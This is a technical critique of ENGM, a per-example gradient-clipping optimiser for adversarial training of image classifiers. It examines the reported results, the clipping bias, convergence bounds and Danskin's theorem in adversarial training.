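| SNGM | 47.75 | 51.95 | 46.80 | 9.9 | 83.73 |
| Fixed length | 46.54 | 50.05 | 44.04 | 12.0 | 82.91 |
| N-ENGM | 48.06 | 52.19 | 48.79 | 6.5 | 84.36 |
| A-ENGM | 48.46 | 52.46 | 49.75 | 5.1 | 83.61 |
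| ENGM | 49.24 | 53.04 | 52.76 | 3.9 | 83.44 |

ENGM's accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.5 points higher than momentum SGD's, and its natural accuracy is 1.3 points lower. The gain is slightly larger under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, so ENGM does not seem to produce the false robustness that Croce and Hein exposed in other defences. N-ENGM achieves about half of ENGM's gain, takes a quarter more time per update and loses only 0.3 points of natural accuracy. Batch clipping achieves a third of ENGM's gain with almost no drawback.

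The advantage is much larger at the last checkpoint, where ENGM leads momentum SGD by 8.6 points under PGD-20. Early stopping removes most of that lead, since the best checkpoints differ by only 2.2 points. ENGM's resistance to robust overfitting is therefore mainly a convenience for anyone who already stops early.

The reported overfitting of 3.9% for ENGM does not match its checkpoints. A fall from 53.04% to 52.76% is a relative drop of about 0.5%, whereas a 3.9% drop would put the last checkpoint near 51.0%. The other six figures match their checkpoints, apart from a small rounding difference for A-ENGM. ENGM has the least overfitting whether the correct figure is 3.9% or 0.5%, but it is unclear how close it comes to eliminating overfitting.

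The length of the runs is also uncertain. Dabouei and colleagues give 120 epochs as their default, but they repeat the same results for momentum SGD and ENGM in a later comparison that they say used 200 epochs.

Batch clipping's gain of 0.8 points is surprisingly large for a threshold of 25. The norm of an averaged gradient cannot exceed the mean norm of the gradients in the batch, and at 8/255 the mean gradient norm over the whole run was about 10. The averaged gradient should therefore seldom have reached 25, except perhaps in the epochs with the longest gradients. In the AlexNet experiment of Nobile and Grohs, a batch threshold of 15 shortened only 0.13% of the averaged gradients, about one per epoch, and training went much as it did without clipping. Either a few clipped updates matter a great deal in adversarial training, or part of the gain is variation between runs.

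The fixed-length rule helps test the idea that high gradient variance is what holds momentum SGD back. If every gradient has length $\ell$, the variance cannot exceed $\ell^2$, so this rule limits the variance at least as tightly as ENGM with the same threshold. Yet it did slightly worse than momentum SGD on every measure except overfitting, so limiting the variance is evidently not enough.

A likely reason is that the fixed-length rule lengthens the short gradients of images that the network already fits well, which gives these images as much influence as the ones it gets wrong. The paper's text sets $\ell$ to $\alpha$, but its formula makes it 1. If $\ell$ was 1, the updates may also have been too small.

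ENGM becomes the fixed-length rule when $\alpha$ is smaller than the norm of every gradient in the mini-batch, and momentum SGD when $\alpha$ is larger than all of the norms. It does better at intermediate values of $\alpha$ than either of these rules, which suggests that keeping the differences in length among short gradients while removing those among long ones helps. These results do not explain why, and ENGM also differs from momentum SGD in the size of its steps.

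### The learning-rate confound

A threshold of 5 is half the mean gradient norm of momentum SGD at 8/255. With gradients this long, ENGM at least halves the mean length of the gradients it averages, so it does more than restrain a few outliers. This usually shortens the averaged gradient and therefore the update. Momentum SGD with a lower learning rate might therefore give some of the same benefit.

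Suppose that clipping multiplied every gradient by the same factor $\kappa$. Optimisers normally add weight decay after clipping, so one update without momentum would be

$$\theta-\eta(\kappa g+\lambda\theta)=\theta-\kappa\eta\Big(g+\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\theta\Big).$$

At $\kappa=\tfrac12$, a learning rate of 0.1 with weight decay of 0.0005 acts like a learning rate of 0.05 with weight decay of 0.001. The same holds with momentum. Dabouei and colleagues liken training at very small $\alpha$ to training with a very small learning rate. They also stress that slight changes in weight decay can alter robust accuracy drastically, and suggest that strong weight decay helps momentum SGD by limiting the influence of images with large gradients. The seven-way comparison does not include momentum SGD with the learning rate halved and the weight decay doubled, which would be the obvious control.

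The size of the reduction also changes during training. Under momentum SGD, gradients grow after the learning-rate cut. If they also grow under ENGM, the fixed threshold shortens them more, which in effect cuts the learning rate again just as robust overfitting sets in.

A uniform reduction may matter less than it seems. In layers that feed into normalisation, Defazio's balance between gradient and weight decay implies that each update eventually changes the weights by a relative amount $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. Halving $\eta$ and doubling $\lambda$ leaves this amount unchanged. But this balance develops slowly, and it does not apply to the final layer of ResNet-18, which has no normalisation after it.

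The results for SNGM and batch clipping offer some evidence that the direction of the averaged gradient matters as well as its length. Both methods control its length without changing its direction, and they achieved 40% and 33% of ENGM's gain under AutoAttack. But the comparison is uneven, because ENGM caps each example's gradient at 5, which also limits the average to 5, while batch clipping allowed an average as long as 25. A run of batch clipping at 5, or at the typical length of ENGM's averaged gradient, would have been more informative.

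Nobile and Grohs made a fairer comparison in natural training. For both batch and per-example clipping, they tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and thresholds of 1, 15, 30 and 45, and selected settings on 5,000 held-out images. AlexNet reached a test accuracy on CIFAR-100 of 58.0% with momentum SGD, 58.8% with batch clipping and 64.6% with per-example clipping. All three did best at a learning rate of 0.01. The learning rates they tried were far apart, but a smaller step alone is unlikely to explain why per-example clipping beat batch clipping by nearly six points.

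This supports per-example clipping in general more than it supports ENGM's particular threshold. The best threshold for AlexNet, 45, was above the mean gradient norm throughout training, and late in the run it shortened about 11 of the 64 gradients in each mini-batch. ENGM's threshold is well below the mean. Per-example clipping also helped AlexNet fit the training data, raising its training accuracy from 81.0% to 88.9%. ENGM, however, should make the training images harder to fit if it works by reducing the memorisation of hard images, as the findings of Lee and colleagues suggest it might.

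### Choosing the threshold

Dabouei and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of values. Large values gave the same results as momentum SGD, while small values reduced overfitting but lowered both natural and robust accuracy. The best compromise was 5 for ENGM and 0.5 for N-ENGM. If those two thresholds are equivalent, weight gradients have about ten times the norm of input gradients.

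They measured robust accuracy in this search with AutoAttack, which they describe running on the test images. If the search used those images, ENGM's 49.24% is the best of several test results, so it is probably a little too high. They ran momentum SGD at its standard settings.

For larger networks, they scale $\alpha$ with the square root of the number of weights. From ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10, the factor is $\sqrt{48.2/11.1}\approx2.08$, and $\alpha$ becomes 10.4. This reasoning works if a typical weight has a gradient of the same size in both networks, since the norm of a vector with $n$ entries of similar size grows as $\sqrt n$. But width, depth and normalisation can all change the size of a typical weight's gradient. Setting $\alpha$ to a fixed fraction of the measured mean gradient norm would avoid this assumption.

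Setting the threshold relative to the measured norm would also make results at different perturbation sizes easier to compare. The mean norm grows with the perturbation, so $\alpha=5$ is above the mean in natural training but only about a third of it at 10/255. If Dabouei and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 5 throughout, ENGM's growing advantage at larger perturbations may partly reflect heavier clipping.

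## What a convergence rate independent of gradient variance means

Dabouei and colleagues also justify ENGM theoretically. They describe the convergence of momentum SGD as $O(\sigma^2)$, that of SNGM as $O(\sigma)$ and that of ENGM as $O(\alpha)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the gradient variance and $\alpha$ is a clipping threshold that the user chooses. Adversarial training raises $\sigma^2$, so by their argument ENGM should handle it better than the other two. None of the three expressions includes the number of updates, so comparing the optimisers requires the full bounds.

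### The bounds behind the abbreviations

Let $F(\theta)$ be the average loss over the training images under the perturbations used in training, and let $\Delta$ be its starting value minus its minimum. Suppose that $F$ is smooth with constant $M$, meaning that moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the gradient of $F$ by at most $Mr$. The adversarial loss may break this assumption, given the jumps that Liu and colleagues found, but all the theorems below rely on it or a milder version.

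One update of plain SGD, with mini-batches of $B$ images, then changes the expected loss by at most

$$-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta M}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla F(\theta_t)\rVert^2+\frac{\eta^2M\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

The negative part is the progress from following the true gradient, and the positive part is the cost of the noise. Over the whole run the loss cannot fall by more than $\Delta$. Adding up $T$ updates and rearranging gives, for any learning rate up to $1/M$,

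$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E\lVert\nabla F(\theta_t)\rVert^2\le\frac{2\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta M\sigma^2}{B}.$$

More updates shrink the term with $\Delta$ but not the noise term, which falls only with a lower learning rate or a larger mini-batch. The best constant learning rate for a long run makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{8\Delta M/(BT)}$. This is the standard theorem's $1/\sqrt T$ rate, and it applies to the squared length of the gradient, so halving the gradient's length takes sixteen times as many updates.

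In this tuned bound, the number of updates needed is proportional to $\sigma^2$. The variance of 185.2 that Dabouei and colleagues measured at 8/255 is 57% above its natural value, so if nothing else changed, adversarial training would need 57% more updates for the same guarantee. This increase matters, but it is modest beside the tenfold increase in computation from the attack.

For momentum SGD, Zhao and colleagues take a bound from a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues, which Dabouei and colleagues also cite. If $\eta\le(1-\beta)^2/((1+\beta)M)$, then

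$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E\lVert\nabla F(\theta_t)\rVert^2\le\frac{2(1-\beta)\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta M\sigma^2}{(1-\beta)^2B}+\frac{4\eta^2M^2\sigma^2}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

After many updates at a fixed learning rate, only the terms with $\sigma^2$ remain, and "$O(\sigma^2)$" is presumably shorthand for them. But these terms also contain the learning rate $\eta$, which the usual training recipe divides by ten twice. Each cut shrinks the terms even if the variance grows, as long as it grows less than tenfold. If the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt T$, the whole bound goes to zero however large $\sigma^2$ is.

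The bound that Zhao and colleagues prove for SNGM is

$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E\lVert\nabla F(\theta_t)\rVert\le\frac{2(1-\beta)\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{(1+\beta)M\eta}{(1-\beta)^2}+\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt B}.$$

This bound is on the length of the gradient, whereas the bound for momentum SGD was on the squared length. A bound of order $\sigma^2$ on the squared length implies a bound of order $\sigma$ on the length, so the change from $O(\sigma^2)$ to $O(\sigma)$ comes largely from measuring the length instead of its square.

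SNGM's bound is worse in one respect, because its last term depends on neither the learning rate nor the number of updates. With a variance of 185.2 and mini-batches of 128, that term is 2.4. Zhao and colleagues make it shrink by growing the mini-batch with the square root of the total number of gradient computations, which gives SNGM the same order of convergence as momentum SGD.

### What clipping does to the variance

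For ENGM, Dabouei and colleagues first prove that clipping limits the variance to $4\alpha^2$, whatever the distribution of the gradients. Let $h_i=w_ig_i$ be the clipped gradient of example $i$ and $\bar h$ the average of all the clipped gradients. Each $h_i$ has length at most $\alpha$, and so does $\bar h$. Two vectors of length at most $\alpha$ are at most $2\alpha$ apart, so the squared distance between $h_i$ and $\bar h$ is at most $4\alpha^2$.

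Expanding the square gives a bound four times smaller:

$$\mathbb E\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert h_i\rVert^2-\lVert\bar h\rVert^2\le\alpha^2.$$

The variance of the clipped gradients is at most $\alpha^2$, which it reaches when every clipped gradient has length $\alpha$ and their mean is zero. At the usual threshold of $\alpha = 5$, the variance is at most 25, compared with 185.2 without clipping.

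However, this is the spread of the clipped gradients around their own average. To lower $F$, they need to be close to the true average gradient $\bar g$, and their mean squared distance from it has another component:

$$\mathbb E\lVert h_i-\bar g\rVert^2=\mathbb E\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2+\lVert\bar h-\bar g\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the squared length of the clipping bias. It is zero for momentum SGD, and the theorem on the variance does not bound it. A clipping threshold close to zero would remove nearly all the variance, but only by removing nearly all the gradient.

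In their second theorem, Dabouei and colleagues assume that the average loss is smooth and conclude that, for any positive $\alpha$ and any number of updates, ENGM "has the convergence of $O(\alpha)$". They leave the proof to a supplement, but the statement can be tested without it.

ENGM's "$O(\alpha)$" bound cannot be right if it means that the true gradient shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$. ENGM's momentum never exceeds $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ in length, so at $\beta=0.9$ an update moves the weights by at most $10\eta\alpha$. For a fixed number of updates, a small enough $\alpha$ leaves the weights and the length of the gradient almost unchanged. A full bound on the gradient must therefore contain a term that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, which "$O(\alpha)$" lacks.

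### A variance-free bound on the wrong quantity

A bound without the variance does exist for clipped gradients. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, repeated the argument for plain SGD with a clipped gradient $h_t$ in place of the unclipped one. Because the clipped gradient is never longer than $\alpha$, the cost of each step is at most $\eta^2M\alpha^2/2$, and the total comes to

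$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E\langle\nabla F(\theta_t),h_t\rangle\le\frac{\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta M\alpha^2}{2}.$$

At a learning rate of $1/\sqrt T$, the right side shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ and does not contain $\sigma^2$. The argument also holds for an average of clipped gradients, because its norm is also at most $\alpha$.

The quantity on the left is the inner product of the true gradient and the clipped one. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. In plain SGD, the expected inner product equals the squared length of the true gradient, so if it goes to zero, the true gradient must too. With clipping, the expected inner product can reach zero while the true gradient is still large, because the clipped gradients can cancel out.

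Chen and colleagues consider a single weight $x$ and three training examples at −3, −3 and 9. The loss on an example at $a$ is $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$, so its gradient is $x-a$. The average gradient is $x-1$, so the best weight is 1. At $x=1$, the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping with a threshold of 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose average is 1/3, so gradient descent moves the weight away from the optimum.

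It comes to rest where the clipped gradients cancel. Let the two examples at −3 keep their gradients of $x+3$ each, and let clipping shorten the gradient of the example at 9 to $-\alpha$. They cancel when $2(x+3)=\alpha$, or

$$x=-3+\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

This holds for thresholds up to 8. From there on, clipping no longer affects any of the gradients at the optimum.

| Threshold | Resting point | True gradient there | Loss above the minimum |
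|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At −2.5, the expected inner product is exactly zero, which is consistent with the variance-free bound, but the true gradient is −3.5. Lowering the learning rate or training for longer only brings the weight closer to −2.5. ENGM's momentum does not help either, because a decaying sum of updates that average zero also averages zero.

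The example also contradicts a weaker reading of the second theorem, in which the true gradient eventually falls to some fixed multiple of $\alpha$. Lowering the threshold makes the final gradient larger, up to a limit of 4. The published theorem assumes only smoothness, which the three-point loss satisfies. One could repair the theorem by applying it to the inner product instead of the gradient, or by adding an assumption that keeps the bias small.

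### How far clipping can leave the weights from a stationary point

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out the size of this error for smooth losses in general. If all one knows about the noise is that its variance is at most $\sigma^2$, then clipped SGD with a small learning rate brings the length of the true gradient down to the order of

$$\min\Big(\sigma,\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha}\Big)$$

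and may get no further. They also prove that no better general guarantee exists. For any threshold up to $2\sigma$, there is a smooth loss on which the true gradient is at least $\sigma/12$ wherever clipped SGD can come to rest. For larger thresholds the corresponding figure is $\sigma^2/(6\alpha)$.

Their construction resembles the three-point example. About 7% of the examples have their minimum at $-4\sigma$ and the rest have theirs at zero, so the best weight is about $-0.27\sigma$. Clipping at a threshold of $2\sigma$ halves the pull of the rare examples, and the weight stops at about $-0.14\sigma$, where the true gradient is about $\sigma/8$. Clipping does harm here because the long gradients all point in the same direction.

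Koloskova and colleagues extend the analysis to private training, which clips each example's gradient before averaging and then adds random noise. Without the added noise, the method is ENGM without momentum. Up to constant factors, the squared length of the true gradient then falls to

$$\min\Big(\sigma^2,\frac{\sigma^4}{\alpha^2}\Big)+\frac{\eta M\sigma^2}{B}+\frac{\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\Delta^2}{\eta^2T^2\alpha^2}.$$

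The last term, which grows as the threshold shrinks, is missing from "$O(\alpha)$". Dabouei and colleagues' result on the variance could plausibly replace $\sigma^2$ with $\alpha^2$ in the noise term, $\eta M\sigma^2/B$. It cannot remove the variance from the bias, because the lower bounds of Koloskova and colleagues show that the bias does depend on the variance.

For the adversarial run at 8/255, $\sigma$ is 13.6. With $\alpha=5$, $\sigma^2/\alpha$ is 37, so the smaller of $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2/\alpha$ is 13.6. The mean length of the gradients in that run was 10.0, so their average cannot be longer than 10.0. The guarantee therefore adds no information unless the omitted constant is well below 1. The lower bound is $13.6/12\approx1.1$, so there is some smooth loss with this variance on which ENGM would stop at a true gradient of length at least 1.1.

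These numbers are only a rough guide to scale, because the measured variance is not the constant in the theorem. The loss that attains the lower bound is also artificial, and the bias on CIFAR-10 may be far smaller. Still, $\sigma^2/\alpha$ would fall to 1 only if the threshold rose to 185, and ENGM would then clip few gradients and behave almost exactly like momentum SGD.

### Larger mini-batches

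A larger mini-batch does not reduce ENGM's clipping bias, because ENGM clips before it averages. For a random mini-batch of any size, the expected value of the average clipped gradient is the average clipped gradient over the whole training set. In the three-point example with a threshold of 1, ENGM settles at −2.5 even if every update uses all three examples. Accordingly, $B$ divides the noise term but not the bias in the bound for per-example clipping.

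Batch clipping averages the gradients before clipping them, which cancels much of the noise. In the three-point example, the possible mini-batches of two have average positions of −3, 3 and 3. Batch clipping at a threshold of 1 settles at 2.5, on the other side of the optimum, where the true gradient is 1.5. When the mini-batch contains all three examples, there is no noise and it settles at the optimum, 1.

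The formula of Koloskova and colleagues also applies to batch clipping if we treat the mini-batch average as a single noisy gradient. With 128 images, the variance of this average is $185.2/128\approx1.4$. The bias is of order $1.4/25\approx0.06$ at the threshold of 25 that Dabouei and colleagues used for batch clipping, and about 0.3 at a threshold of 5. For ENGM, the bias is of order 13.6. Doubling the mini-batch would halve the estimates for batch clipping but leave the estimate for ENGM unchanged.

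### What no optimiser can achieve

One might hope for a better rule that removes the dependence on variance without adding a bias. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that this is impossible for smooth losses in general. In their model an algorithm may choose any setting of the weights and ask for a noisy gradient there. The noise averages to zero and has variance at most $\sigma^2$. To bring the expected length of the true gradient down to $\epsilon$, any algorithm needs in the worst case at least

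$$\text{constant}\times\frac{\Delta M\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4}$$

such queries. (Here $\epsilon$ is the target length, not the perturbation size.) The bound holds for random as well as deterministic algorithms, once $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\sigma$. SGD matches it up to a constant, so no optimiser can improve on SGD by more than a constant factor across this whole class of problems. ENGM learns about the loss only through the noisy gradients of single images, so the bound covers it too.

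The proof uses a loss for which an algorithm must discover about $\Delta M/\epsilon^2$ relevant weights one after another. Noise makes the gradient for the next weight zero on most queries and very large with a probability of about $\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$, so that its average is correct. Each discovery then takes about $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ queries, and multiplying this by the number of weights gives the bound. Clipping would work poorly on this loss because the algorithm needs the information in the rare large gradients.

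Nobody has shown that image classifiers resemble this chain. Arjevani and colleagues rule out a guarantee for all smooth losses, but an optimiser can still be faster on a particular one. Dabouei and colleagues assume only that the average loss is smooth, so their guarantee also covers all smooth losses. It would contradict the lower bound if it meant that ENGM reaches any required gradient length in a number of updates that does not grow with the variance.

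With a finite training set, gradient noise can be avoided altogether by computing the gradient on every image. For CIFAR-10, this takes 50,000 queries per update, one for each training image. Up to constants, full-batch gradient descent needs fewer queries than SGD when $\epsilon$ is below $\sigma/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.06 at the measured variance. Its guarantee really is independent of gradient variance, but few people would train this way because each update takes a full epoch, so a thousand updates would take a thousand epochs.

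Variance-reduction methods such as SPIDER and SNVRG reduce the effect of gradient variance on the amount of computation needed, but don't remove it. They compute the gradient of the same example at two nearby settings of the weights and use the difference to correct earlier estimates. The number of gradients they compute grows as $\sigma/\epsilon^3 + \sigma^2/\epsilon^2$, which Arjevani and colleagues show to be optimal. These methods need each example's gradient to change gradually, in the mean-square sense, as the weights move. This assumption is more doubtful in adversarial training than in natural training, because an image's worst perturbation can switch abruptly.

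### When the clipping bias is small

The worst cases involve lopsided noise, and practical gradients may be better behaved. Chen and colleagues consider noise $\xi$ that is symmetric, meaning that $\xi$ and $-\xi$ are equally likely. They prove that, if the true gradient is no longer than $\tfrac34\alpha$,

$$\mathbb E\langle\nabla F,h\rangle\ge q\,\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2,\qquad q=P\big(\lVert\xi\rVert<\alpha/4\big).$$

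For longer gradients, the right side becomes $\tfrac34q\alpha\lVert\nabla F\rVert$. Together with the variance-free bound on the inner product, this forces the true gradient towards zero, as long as $q$ stays above a fixed positive value.

The variance still matters, because $q$ depends on the size of the noise relative to the threshold. In another of their examples, two training examples lie at −3 and 3 and the threshold is 1. The noise is symmetric, but it always has length 3, so $q$ is zero. For any weight between −2 and 2, the two clipped gradients are 1 and −1, so they cancel on average and do not pull the optimiser towards the optimum at 0. At ENGM's threshold of 5, $q$ is the share of images whose gradients lie within 1.25 of the average gradient. Dabouei and colleagues do not report this share. It could be substantial if the average gradient is short, because well-fitted images have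 very short gradients.

To check the symmetry condition, Chen and colleagues projected gradients from private training on two real datasets onto random planes. The distributions were asymmetric at the start but soon became nearly symmetric, which helps explain why private training works with thresholds that clip most gradients. The result is weaker evidence of symmetry in adversarial training, where hard images still produce large gradients after the model has fitted the easy ones. If those hard images push the weights in a shared direction, the noise is asymmetric, as in the three-point example. A random projection mixes millions of weights and could easily hide an asymmetry confined to a few directions.

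Recent experiments on simple convex losses agree with this theory. In *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026), the error of clipped SGD under asymmetric noise reached a plateau, which was lower for larger thresholds. The error kept falling under symmetric noise with a constant threshold, and under asymmetric noise when the threshold was set according to the planned length of the run. The paper also shows why a small bias can matter. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, a leftover gradient of length $b$ displaces the solution by $b/\lambda$ and raises the loss by $b^2/(2\lambda)$. For example, a gradient of 0.1 moves the solution by 10 if the curvature is 0.01.

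Clipped SGD can also reach a true stationary point when the noise is not symmetric. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves convergence when the noise never exceeds a fixed length and the threshold is large enough relative to that length. The three-point example fits this result, since its noise is never longer than 8 and thresholds of 8 or more do no harm. But if a dataset has even one extreme image, the necessary threshold may be so large that clipping hardly ever happens.

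*Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) relies on a strong growth condition, which limits the size of each individual gradient to a multiple of the size of the average gradient. When the average gradient is zero, every example's gradient must also be zero, so clipping has no effect. Networks that fit every training image come close to this, and they are common in natural training but not in adversarial training at 8/255. The condition therefore holds best in natural training, where Dabouei and colleagues see the least need for ENGM.

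### Other ways in which clipping can speed up training

Some sound theorems do show that clipping improves convergence, but not by making the rate independent of a finite variance. One group concerns losses that are much steeper in some places than in others. Ordinary smoothness sets a single limit on the curvature everywhere, so the learning rate has to suit the region where curvature is highest. Koloskova and colleagues use a relaxed condition that allows curvature as large as $L_0+L_1\lVert\nabla F\rVert$, where $L_0$ and $L_1$ are constants. Clipping prevents large steps where the gradient is large, and their theorem allows learning rates up to $1/(9(L_0+\alpha L_1))$, which can be much higher than the limit for unclipped SGD. They cite measurements on a recurrent language model in which the curvature late in training was up to 1,000 times smaller than at the start.

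The advantage is being able to use a higher learning rate. Dabouei and colleagues do not report using one for ENGM, and momentum SGD is already stable at the usual rate of 0.1. Batch clipping also provides this benefit by limiting large steps, with almost no extra computation.

Other theorems cover noise with tails so heavy that its variance may be infinite. The standard bound for SGD is then useless, but clipping can restore a guarantee. Nobile and Grohs review several such results for non-convex losses and note that one approach requires choosing learning rates and thresholds based on the initial loss gap and the desired confidence level. ENGM's threshold is constant, and the argument for it depends on the variance rising moderately but staying finite.

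### Whether faster convergence explains ENGM's results

The convergence theory predicts that as the threshold $\alpha$ rises, clipping bias falls and ENGM can approach the stationary points of the adversarial loss more closely. Yet ENGM's robust accuracy is best at a moderate threshold, where its bias may be considerable. The fixed-length rule also limits the variance but brought no gain in robust accuracy, which counts against explaining the moderate threshold as the best compromise between bias and variance.

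Faster convergence also makes ENGM's robust overfitting hard to explain. ENGM overfits much less than momentum SGD, whereas an optimiser that lowered the training loss faster would be expected to overfit sooner. Its lead over momentum SGD is also largest at the end of training, when a difference in speed should matter least. Dabouei and colleagues' learning curves for the different optimisers show robust test accuracy, not training loss, so they give no direct evidence that ENGM minimises the adversarial loss faster.

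A more plausible explanation is that the clipping bias itself helps. Suppose that the example at 9 in the three-point case is a labelling error and that new data lie at −3. The optimum for the training data, 1, then has a test loss of 8, whereas the point where ENGM settles, −2.5, has a test loss of 0.125. Clipping has moved the solution from the mean of the data towards the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Lee and colleagues improved robust accuracy by removing hard images late in training, which suggests that clipping could help in a similar way on real images.

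Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear and logistic regression, clipping is equivalent to replacing the loss with a Huber-type loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. Deep networks have no such simple equivalent, because rescaling each gradient according to its length generally produces directions that are not the gradient of any function. In that case ENGM has points where it comes to rest but no loss of its own that it steadily reduces, so describing it as optimising a more robust objective is only loosely correct.

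Discounting images with long gradients can also cause harm. Koloskova and colleagues note that under-represented classes tend to have longer gradients, so private training with clipping treats them less fairly. A long gradient may come from a mislabelled image or, equally, from an unusual one that the network ought to learn. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the problem is less visible there than it might be on other datasets.

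The theory therefore gives little reason to attribute ENGM's gains to faster convergence. Lower gradient variance and the smaller effective learning rate that clipping produces may still contribute. A direct test would be to compute the average adversarial gradient over the whole training set at saved checkpoints, for ENGM and for momentum SGD at several learning rates. If the gains come from the clipping bias, ENGM should end training with an average gradient that has a larger norm than momentum SGD's, yet still have higher robust accuracy.

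## Convergence guarantees that account for the inner attack

The convergence theorems for momentum SGD, SNGM and ENGM treat the adversarial loss as an ordinary function whose gradient the optimiser can sample. In adversarial training, however, the perturbed images change whenever the weights change, and the attack only approximates the worst perturbation. A guarantee for the whole procedure has to show that the gradient at the attacked images is a useful direction for updating the weights, even when the attack doesn't reach the maximum loss.

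### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the worst-case loss, and let $S^\star(\theta)$ contain every perturbation that attains it. Danskin's theorem, which dates from 1966, assumes that $S$ is closed and bounded and that the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. A small move of the weights in direction $d$ then changes $\phi$ at the rate

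$$D_d\,\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S^\star(\theta)}\big\langle d,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big\rangle.$$

If only one perturbation attains the maximum, the right side is the inner product of $d$ with a single vector, which is the gradient of $\phi$. The training program can therefore compute this gradient while treating the perturbation as a constant.

A simple example is the loss $\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$, where $\theta$ is the only weight and the perturbation $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. If $\theta$ is also between −1 and 1, the worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which has slope $\theta$. Differentiating the original loss with respect to $\theta$, with $\delta$ held fixed at its worst value, gives $\delta$, which also equals $\theta$. The slopes match because, although the worst perturbation shifts as the weight changes,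 a small shift near a maximum has no first-order effect on the loss.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, which is only approximate. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to networks without continuous gradients, but this version also needs at least one optimal perturbation. If the perturbation is suboptimal, the computed gradient can be zero even though the weights could still improve, and training then stalls.

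### When the usual gradient points uphill

Mądry and colleagues claimed, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the worst-case loss falls when the weights move against any nonzero gradient computed at a perturbation that maximises the loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* with a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

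Cevher, one of their co-authors, gives a very short counterexample to the corollary in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The loss is $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ the loss is zero for every $\delta$, so every $\delta$ is a worst perturbation. Suppose the attack returns $\delta=1$. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is then 1, so by the corollary, lowering $\theta$ should reduce the worst-case loss, but $|\theta|$ rises in both directions. In Danskin's formula, the rate of change in direction $d$ is the maximum of $d\delta$ over $\delta$ in that range, which is 1 for both $d=1$ and $d=-1$.

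This is enough to refute the corollary, but $\theta=0$ is the minimum, so no descent direction exists there anyway. A second weight gives a more troubling case. Let the loss be $2\delta\theta_1+\tfrac12\theta_2^2$, so that the worst-case loss is $2|\theta_1|+\tfrac12\theta_2^2$, and start at $(0,1)$, where it is 0.5. With $\delta=1$ the gradient is $(2,1)$, and a step of size $t$ against it changes the worst-case loss to

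$$4t+\tfrac12(1-t)^2=0.5+3t+\tfrac12t^2,$$

which is higher for every positive $t$. Yet lowering $\theta_2$ alone would reduce the loss. The gradient at $\delta=-1$ is $(-2,1)$, and averaging it with $(2,1)$ gives $(0,1)$, which recovers the right direction.

Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), the method that Latorre and colleagues propose, generalises this averaging. For a direction to lower the worst-case loss, it must lower the loss at every worst perturbation at once. Given $M$ adversarial examples with weight gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$, the steepest such direction is the negative of the shortest weighted average:

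$$-\sum_m a_m g_m,\qquad a=\arg\min_{a_m\ge0,\ \sum_m a_m=1}\Big\lVert\sum_m a_m g_m\Big\rVert.$$

In the two-weight example, the answer is $(0,-1)$. The full set of worst perturbations may be infinite, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as using a finite sample to approximate the best direction for the full set. Each DDi update needs several attacks and weight gradients, whereas ordinary adversarial training needs one of each.

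Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10. With smooth activations and no batch normalisation, DDi raised robust accuracy faster early in training than the usual PGD gradient and made training more stable. With ReLU activations and batch normalisation, the combination that most image classifiers use, the usual gradient did better. They say that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher concedes in a lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

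### How much the counterexample matters

The usual method has a reasonable defence because the counterexample needs a tie for the worst perturbation. If the worst perturbation is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the true gradient, and a small enough step against it lowers the loss. Smoothness of the underlying loss does not guarantee this, since $\theta\delta$ is itself smooth. The worst-case loss has to be smooth, and then the corollary holds. In the one-weight example the tie occurs only at $\theta=0$, and for losses like these the exact ties occupy no volume in weight space.

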